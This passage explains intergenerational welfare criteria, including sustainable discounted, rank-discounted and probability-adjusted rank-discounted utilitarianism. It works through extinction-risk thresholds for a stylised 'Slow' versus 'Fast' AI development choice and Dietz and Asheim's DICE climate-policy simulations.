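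Asheim and colleagues show that these criteria satisfy both of Chichilnisky's axioms against dictatorship. For example, the criteria rank a constant stream at 20 above one at 15. Reducing the first stream to 0 from any later date onwards reverses the ranking, so there is no dictatorship of the present. Reducing only that stream's first generation to 0 can also reverse the ranking, at least when the planner discounts at 2% a year, so there is no dictatorship of the future. The criteria do not meet Chichilnisky's full definition of a sustainable preference, which also requires strong Pareto.

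### Sustainable discounted utilitarianism

The simplest member of this class is sustainable discounted utilitarianism, which Asheim and Mitra (2008), in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth*, apply to questions of saving and resource use. Let u₁ be the welfare of the first generation, x′ the stream from the second generation onwards, and W the value of a stream. Then

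W(x) = (1 − β)u₁ + βW(x′) if u₁ ≤ W(x′)

W(x) = W(x′) if u₁ > W(x′)

The value of a constant stream equals its level. For a stream that eventually becomes constant, the planner starts from that final level and works backwards, one generation at a time. As before, the factor 1 − β puts u₁ and W(x′) on the same scale so that they can be compared.

If welfare never falls, the first line always applies, and the criterion gives the same discounted sum as discounted utilitarianism. If welfare never rises, the criterion agrees with maximin, because the stream's value is the level at which it settles, which is also its minimum. The criterion never values a stream more highly than discounted utilitarianism does on the same scale.

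In the standard growth model, discounted utilitarianism and sustainable discounted utilitarianism recommend the same growing path if the return on initial capital is high enough for a discounting planner to want growth. If the return is so low that the discounting planner would run capital down, sustainable discounted utilitarianism instead recommends the highest constant level of consumption.

The criterion also avoids the endless delay that arises under Chichilnisky's sustainable preferences. In the earlier investment example, one generation can drop from 20 to 10 to raise all later ones to 25. At a pure rate of 2%, investing at any date gives a value of 18.2, compared with 20 for never investing, so the planner doesn't invest. When the rate is below about 1.35%, investing is worthwhile, and the first generation should do it because postponing it lowers the value.

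### Slow and Fast, one outcome at a time

The criterion gives different answers for Fast depending on whether the planner judges each outcome separately (ex post) or uses expected welfare (ex ante). The illustrative calculations use a rate of 2% a year unless another is given, and count missing generations at 0 until stated otherwise.

| Outcome | Discounted utilitarianism | Sustainable discounted utilitarianism |
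|---|---|---|
| Slow | 13.51 | 13.51 |
| Fast, humanity survives | 16.39 | 16.39 |
| Fast, extinction branch | 5.41 | 0 |

The criteria differ only in the extinction branch. Discounted utilitarianism counts the 12 units that the present generation enjoys under Fast before humanity ends, which contribute 5.41 to the value of that branch. Under the sustainable version they contribute nothing, because the present is better off than a future at 0. If p is the probability of extinction, the outcome-by-outcome value of Fast under the sustainable version is 16.39(1 − p). This falls below the value of Slow when p exceeds 17.6%, compared with 26.3% under discounted utilitarianism.

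With expected welfare, Fast becomes (12, 20(1 − p), 20(1 − p), …). Later generations expect more than 12 as long as p is below 40%, so they don't count as poorer than the present generation, and the limit is again 26.3%. Averaging hides the outcome in which they do end up poorer, which the criterion was meant to guard against.

Dietz and Asheim prefer the outcome-by-outcome method. They argue that different people will be born in different outcomes, so there is no single future person whose expected welfare the planner could respect. They also prove that this method never gives a higher value than the other method, and gives a lower one when the present might turn out either richer or poorer than the future.

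Judging outcomes separately also limits how much the pure rate can matter.

| Pure rate per year | Highest acceptable risk, discounted utilitarianism | Highest acceptable risk, sustainable version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| 2% | 26.3% | 17.6% |
| 3% | 38.3% | 20.4% |
| 5% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

At discount rates above about 6.7%, a discounted utilitarian would choose Fast even if extinction were certain. Under the sustainable version, the acceptable risk peaks at 21.4% as the rate rises, then falls towards one in six, which is the limit under the expected-minimum version of maximin. Under it, even a very impatient planner cannot use the present generation's gain to offset the loss of everyone after it.

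### Discounting by rank

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism still treats generations differently according to their dates. It gives (10, 5, 20, 20, …) a value of 11.8 and (5, 10, 20, 20, …) a value of 10.8, although the two streams contain the same welfare levels. In 2012, Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim proposed rank-discounted utilitarianism to remove this difference. The planner first arranges the generations from worst off to best off. If x₍₁₎ is the lowest welfare level, x₍₂₎ the next lowest, and so on, the value is

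(1 − β)(x₍₁₎ + βx₍₂₎ + β²x₍₃₎ + …)

Later generations that are poorer than earlier ones rank first and get the largest weights. When welfare rises over time, ranking by welfare gives the same order as ranking by date, so the formula reduces to ordinary discounting. Slow and the surviving branch of Fast therefore keep their values of 13.51 and 16.39. In the extinction branch, the infinitely many missing generations count as having welfare 0 and rank before the present generation, so its 12 units get no weight. The highest acceptable risk is again 17.6%.

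The two criteria can disagree about a temporary disaster. Long's mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion can also protect a poor generation, because it combines a discounted sum with the welfare of the worst-off generation. The table gives the two parts equal weight and normalises the discounted sum by 1 − β.

| Outcome | Discounted | Mixed | Sustainable | Rank-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 13.51 | 11.75 | 13.51 | 13.51 |
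| Fast, no disaster | 16.39 | 14.20 | 16.39 | 16.39 |
| Fast, only the fortieth generation at 9 | 16.39 | 12.70 | 13.67 | 13.06 |
| Fast, everyone from the fortieth onwards at 9 | 16.39 | 12.70 | 9 | 9 |
| Fast, extinction branch | 5.41 | 2.71 | 0 | 0 |

A single poor generation 1,200 years from now has almost no effect on the discounted value, but it makes Slow better than Fast under rank discounting. Fast stays slightly ahead under the sustainable criterion. Unlike maximin, both criteria allow large enough gains elsewhere to make up for the disaster. If survivors under Fast lived at 25 instead of 20, Fast would rank above Slow even with the fortieth generation at 9.

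The sustainable criterion protects poorer future generations by giving no weight to the 38 prosperous generations before the disaster. The disaster reduces the value of the future to 15.04, and those generations are all above that level, so lowering them from 20 to 16 would not change the value of the stream. Under rank discounting, the same loss lowers the value from 13.06 to 11.85. Rank discounting therefore gives weight to losses that the sustainable criterion leaves out, but it does not satisfy stationarity.

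The mixed criterion barely distinguishes one poor generation from endless poverty. The minimum is 9 in both cases and the discounted sum hardly changes, so Fast ranks above Slow even if everyone after the fortieth generation lives at 9. If the planner judges outcomes separately, the highest acceptable extinction risk under the mixed criterion is about 21%. This figure depends on how the planner scales the two parts, and equal weights without the factor 1 − β give 23%. If the planner uses expected welfare instead, the limit under the normalised version is 42%, higher than under discounted utilitarianism, because the present generation is the worst off on both paths and gains from Fast.

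### What score to give non-existence

The 17.6% limit on acceptable risk depends on counting missing generations at 0. If they count at a critical level of 8, the extinction branch becomes (12, 8, 8, …), which has a value of 8 under the sustainable criterion. The limit then rises to 34.4%, compared with 43.8% under discounted utilitarianism. If they count at 12, the limit is 65.7% under both criteria, because the future no longer counts as poorer than the present.

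An alternative is to leave missing generations out of the calculation. Asheim and Zuber (2016), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, do this by adapting rank discounting to people who exist only with some probability. They assume that a person born in one outcome is a different person from anyone born in another. A generation that might live at either 10 or 20, with equal probability, therefore becomes two possible generations, each with a one-half chance of existing.

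One can picture the method as a row of blocks, arranged from the lowest welfare level to the highest. The width of each block is the probability that the people in it will exist. The total width, ν, is the expected number of people who ever live, measured here in generations of equal size. If x[ρ] is the welfare level at distance ρ from the start of the row, the value is the integral

∫ e^(−δρ) [u(x[ρ]) − u(c)] dρ, from ρ = 0 to ρ = ν

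Here δ is the rate at which weights fall with rank, u may give less value to extra welfare at higher levels, and c is the critical level. A generation with a 90% chance of existing takes up 0.9 units of width instead of 1. A generation that does not exist in some outcome takes up no width there, so it counts as neither poor nor rich.

The role of c is more complicated than in critical-level utilitarianism. Adding someone at c makes no difference if everybody else lives at or below c. If others live above c, the newcomer pushes them down the order and reduces their weights, so the newcomer must also live above c for the addition to be neutral. Suppose u is linear, c is 0 and δ is 0.6 per generation, which gives whole generations the same weights as a pure rate of 2% a year. Adding a second generation to one living at 10 is then an improvement only if the second lives above 4.5.

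This feature prevents the repugnant conclusion. If we multiply the value by δ for convenience, any number of generations living at 1 are together worth less than 1, so they can never outweigh a single generation at 10, which is worth 4.5. The same limit also reduces the loss from extinction, because additional generations count for less as their number grows.

### The probability-adjusted criterion on ten generations

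The theorem behind the formula covers only futures with a finite expected population, so suppose history lasts at most ten generations. Slow then has one generation at 10, one at 12 and eight at 20. Fast has one generation at 12 and nine possible generations at 20, with a combined width of 9(1 − p) for those nine. With linear u, the highest acceptable extinction risks are as follows.

| Yearly rate matching the weights | Discounted utilitarianism | Probability-adjusted, c = 0 | Probability-adjusted, c = 8 |
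|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 11.8% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 41.5% | 55.2% |
| 2% | 26.4% | 75.6% | 84.9% |

Asheim and Zuber show that with no rank discounting and c at 0, the formula gives the expected undiscounted total. At higher rank-discount rates, it allows far more danger than any of the criteria above. Two changes explain why. Applying ordinary rank discounting to each outcome and counting missing generations at 0 gives a limit of 17.7% at the 2% rate. Leaving those generations out raises the limit to 26.4%, because the present's 12 units now count in the extinction branch. Combining all outcomes in a single row then raises it to 75.6%.

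The last step matters because the order includes possible people regardless of the outcome in which they live. Under Fast, the worst-off generation is the present one at 12, followed by an expected number of generations at 20. Fast ranks higher once that expected number exceeds 2.2. A longer history makes this threshold easier to reach, so with a maximum of one hundred generations instead of ten, the planner would accept an extinction risk of almost 98%.

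In *Probability Adjusted Rank-Discounted Utilitarianism*, an earlier version of the paper, Asheim and Zuber (2014) warn that planners who use this criterion cannot ignore the distant future. If welfare becomes constant at some date, planners should multiply the probability attached to the final generation by the expected number of generations that follow. In the limit of a very long future, only the lowest welfare level that persists may matter. Studies that stop at an arbitrary date can therefore produce the wrong weights even for people who live before that date.

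When everyone is equally well off, only the expected number of people matters under Asheim and Zuber's criterion. In their example, 10 billion people alive for 100 years is as good as 1 billion alive for 1,000 years. A guaranteed population of 5 billion is also as good as an even chance of 10 billion or nobody. This indifference is the opposite of the aversion to catastrophe that Bommier and Zuber studied.

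The criterion can also favour a higher risk of extinction. If a generation at 10 would be followed by one at 4, the second generation lowers the value from 4.5 to 4.3, again with c at 0. People in the second generation would consider their lives worth living, yet the criterion counts every increase in the chance that they never exist as an improvement. Asheim and Zuber call this a "stark conclusion". They suggest that the planner could have a reason to continue the population if parents' own welfare includes concern for their descendants.

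The criterion also differs from Fleurbaey's ex post equity. In the earlier example of Ann and Bob, the coin toss and the shared fate produce the same row of blocks, so Asheim and Zuber's planner is indifferent, while Fleurbaey's prefers the shared fate. Asheim and Zuber defend their view by arguing that when a catastrophe is possible, it may be right to tolerate more inequality in good outcomes, because the people in the catastrophe have the stronger claim. They also mention, but do not pursue, averaging rank-discounted values over outcomes. In the ten-generation example, that gives the limit of 26.4%.

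### Climate policy with a possible decline

Dietz and Asheim tested sustainable discounted utilitarianism in the 2007 version of Nordhaus's DICE model, which normally predicts strong growth. With climate damage switched off, average consumption per person rises from $6,667 in 2005 to $26,159 in 2105 and more than $80,000 in 2205. If every generation is richer than the last, the sustainable criterion gives the same results as ordinary discounting.

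To allow for decline, they treated eight parameters as uncertain, including productivity growth, population and fossil fuel reserves. They took most of the distributions from Nordhaus but changed two. Their distribution for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide gave a 3% chance of at least 6.3°C, compared with about 0.1% in Nordhaus's. They also made damage rise faster at high temperatures. In Nordhaus's version, 5°C of warming reduces output by 6%. In theirs, it reduces output by 7% under a central estimate and by about 25% under an extreme one, in which 6°C halves output.

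They then ran the model 1,000 times with different parameter values. One policy continued emissions as usual, and two others limited carbon dioxide to 560 or 420 parts per million. Under every policy, consumption fell in some runs, partly because productivity could decline. The probability of falling consumption stayed small and similar across policies during this century. In the next century, it rose markedly under continued emissions but remained roughly steady with emission cuts.

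To compare the policies, Dietz and Asheim converted each consumption stream into an equally good constant level of consumption. The table shows how much each limit raised that level compared with continued emissions, using a pure discount rate of 2% and a curvature of utility of 2.

| Limit and criterion | 5th percentile | Average | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 ppm, discounted | −0.14% | 0.20% | 0.67% |
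| 560 ppm, sustainable | −0.13% | 4.70% | 0.72% |
| 420 ppm, discounted | −1.70% | −0.67% | 0.41% |
| 420 ppm, sustainable | −1.69% | 3.83% | 0.51% |

On average, the stricter limit makes society worse off under discounted utilitarianism and better off under the sustainable version, but the percentiles are almost the same for both criteria. The average gain under the sustainable criterion is larger than the 95th percentile, so fewer than 5% of the draws produce most of it. For the 560 limit, the highest 5% must show an average gain of at least 80%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions about extreme warming and damage, which Dietz and Asheim concede are poorly understood.

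Discounted utilitarianism and the sustainable criterion give identical results when the pure discount rate is zero. As the rate rises, the value of cutting emissions falls under both, but it becomes negative only under discounted utilitarianism. Both limits remain worthwhile under the sustainable criterion at rates up to 5%. In the worked example, the acceptable extinction risk similarly levels off as the rate rises.

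Dietz and Asheim also searched for the best policy under each criterion, using 250 draws. Under the sustainable criterion, emission cuts were at least as large as under the other at every date, and considerably larger in the second half of this century and in the next. Yet at a pure rate of 2%, yearly emissions kept rising for at least a hundred years under both criteria.

DICE averages over the whole world, so it can miss decline in particular places. Dietz and Asheim expect the choice of criterion to matter more in models that separate regions, because climate change could make people in marginal farming areas or on low-lying coasts poorer than their predecessors while others grow richer. The study assumes that climate policy does not affect population, so its figures cover protection from poverty but not cases where policy affects whether humanity goes extinct.

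### A risk that looks better as it approaches

Without risk, planners who apply the sustainable criterion at different dates agree about what remains to be done. When the criterion is averaged over uncertain outcomes, they can disagree. Dietz and Asheim give an example with a discount factor of 0.5 and a choice between a permanent welfare level of 1 and a gamble. The gamble gives a welfare level of 1 for three periods, then either 5 forever or 0 forever, with equal probability. It is worth 0.75 when evaluated in the first period and 1.5 when evaluated in the third, while the safe path is worth 1 in both, so the planner prefers the safe path at first and the gamble later.

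The reason is that planning further ahead reduces the value of success without reducing the importance of failure. In the good outcome, each earlier period at 1 lowers the value, from 5 to 3, then 2, then 1.5. In the bad outcome, the value is 0 from every date, because all the earlier periods are better than the future and so count for nothing.

A variant of Fast shows how large the effect can be. Suppose everyone lives at 12 until some generation launches an AI system. Later generations then either live at 20 or never exist, and those that never exist count as 0. Without a launch, everyone lives at 12 forever. A planner with a pure rate of 2% would accept the following risks, depending on when the planner evaluates the launch.

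| Date of evaluation | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Three generations before launch | 5.7% |
| Two generations before | 9.9% |
| One generation before | 16.7% |
| Generation of the launch | 26.8% |

A discounted utilitarian would accept a 40% risk at every date. The sustainable planner might rule out a launch with a 10% risk, and a later planner using the same criterion might approve it. Dietz and Asheim note that a planner could restore consistency by counting the welfare of earlier generations that a bad outcome would waste. The ranking would then depend on how well people who are already dead had lived. For the probability-adjusted criterion, consistency may also require information about outcomes that did not occur. Asheim and Zuber consider this manageable only in simple cases, and otherwise recommend that planners choose plans with their successors' likely decisions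 in mind.

### When the future is richer

Hammond Equity for the Future does not apply when later generations will be better off than the present. Suppose Fast carried no extinction risk but left AI poorly developed, so that welfare was 12 for the present generation and 15 for all later ones. Every generation from the third onwards would have 5 units less than under Slow. At a pure rate of 2%, Fast would be worth 13.65 and Slow 13.51 under discounted utilitarianism, sustainable discounted utilitarianism and rank discounting. A planner using any of the three would not count the permanent loss as an injustice, because those who bear it would still be richer than the people who benefit.

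Defenders regard this as a strength. Dietz and Asheim share Arrow's objection to demanding heavy sacrifices for descendants who will be much better off, and they see a positive pure rate as a way to avoid such demands. But this objection supports only some limit on sacrifice and does not establish where that limit lies. At a pure rate of 1% instead of 2%, Slow would be worth 15.9 and the disappointing version of Fast 14.2, so all three criteria would favour Slow. Dietz and Asheim leave the right rate open and call for a new discussion of it.
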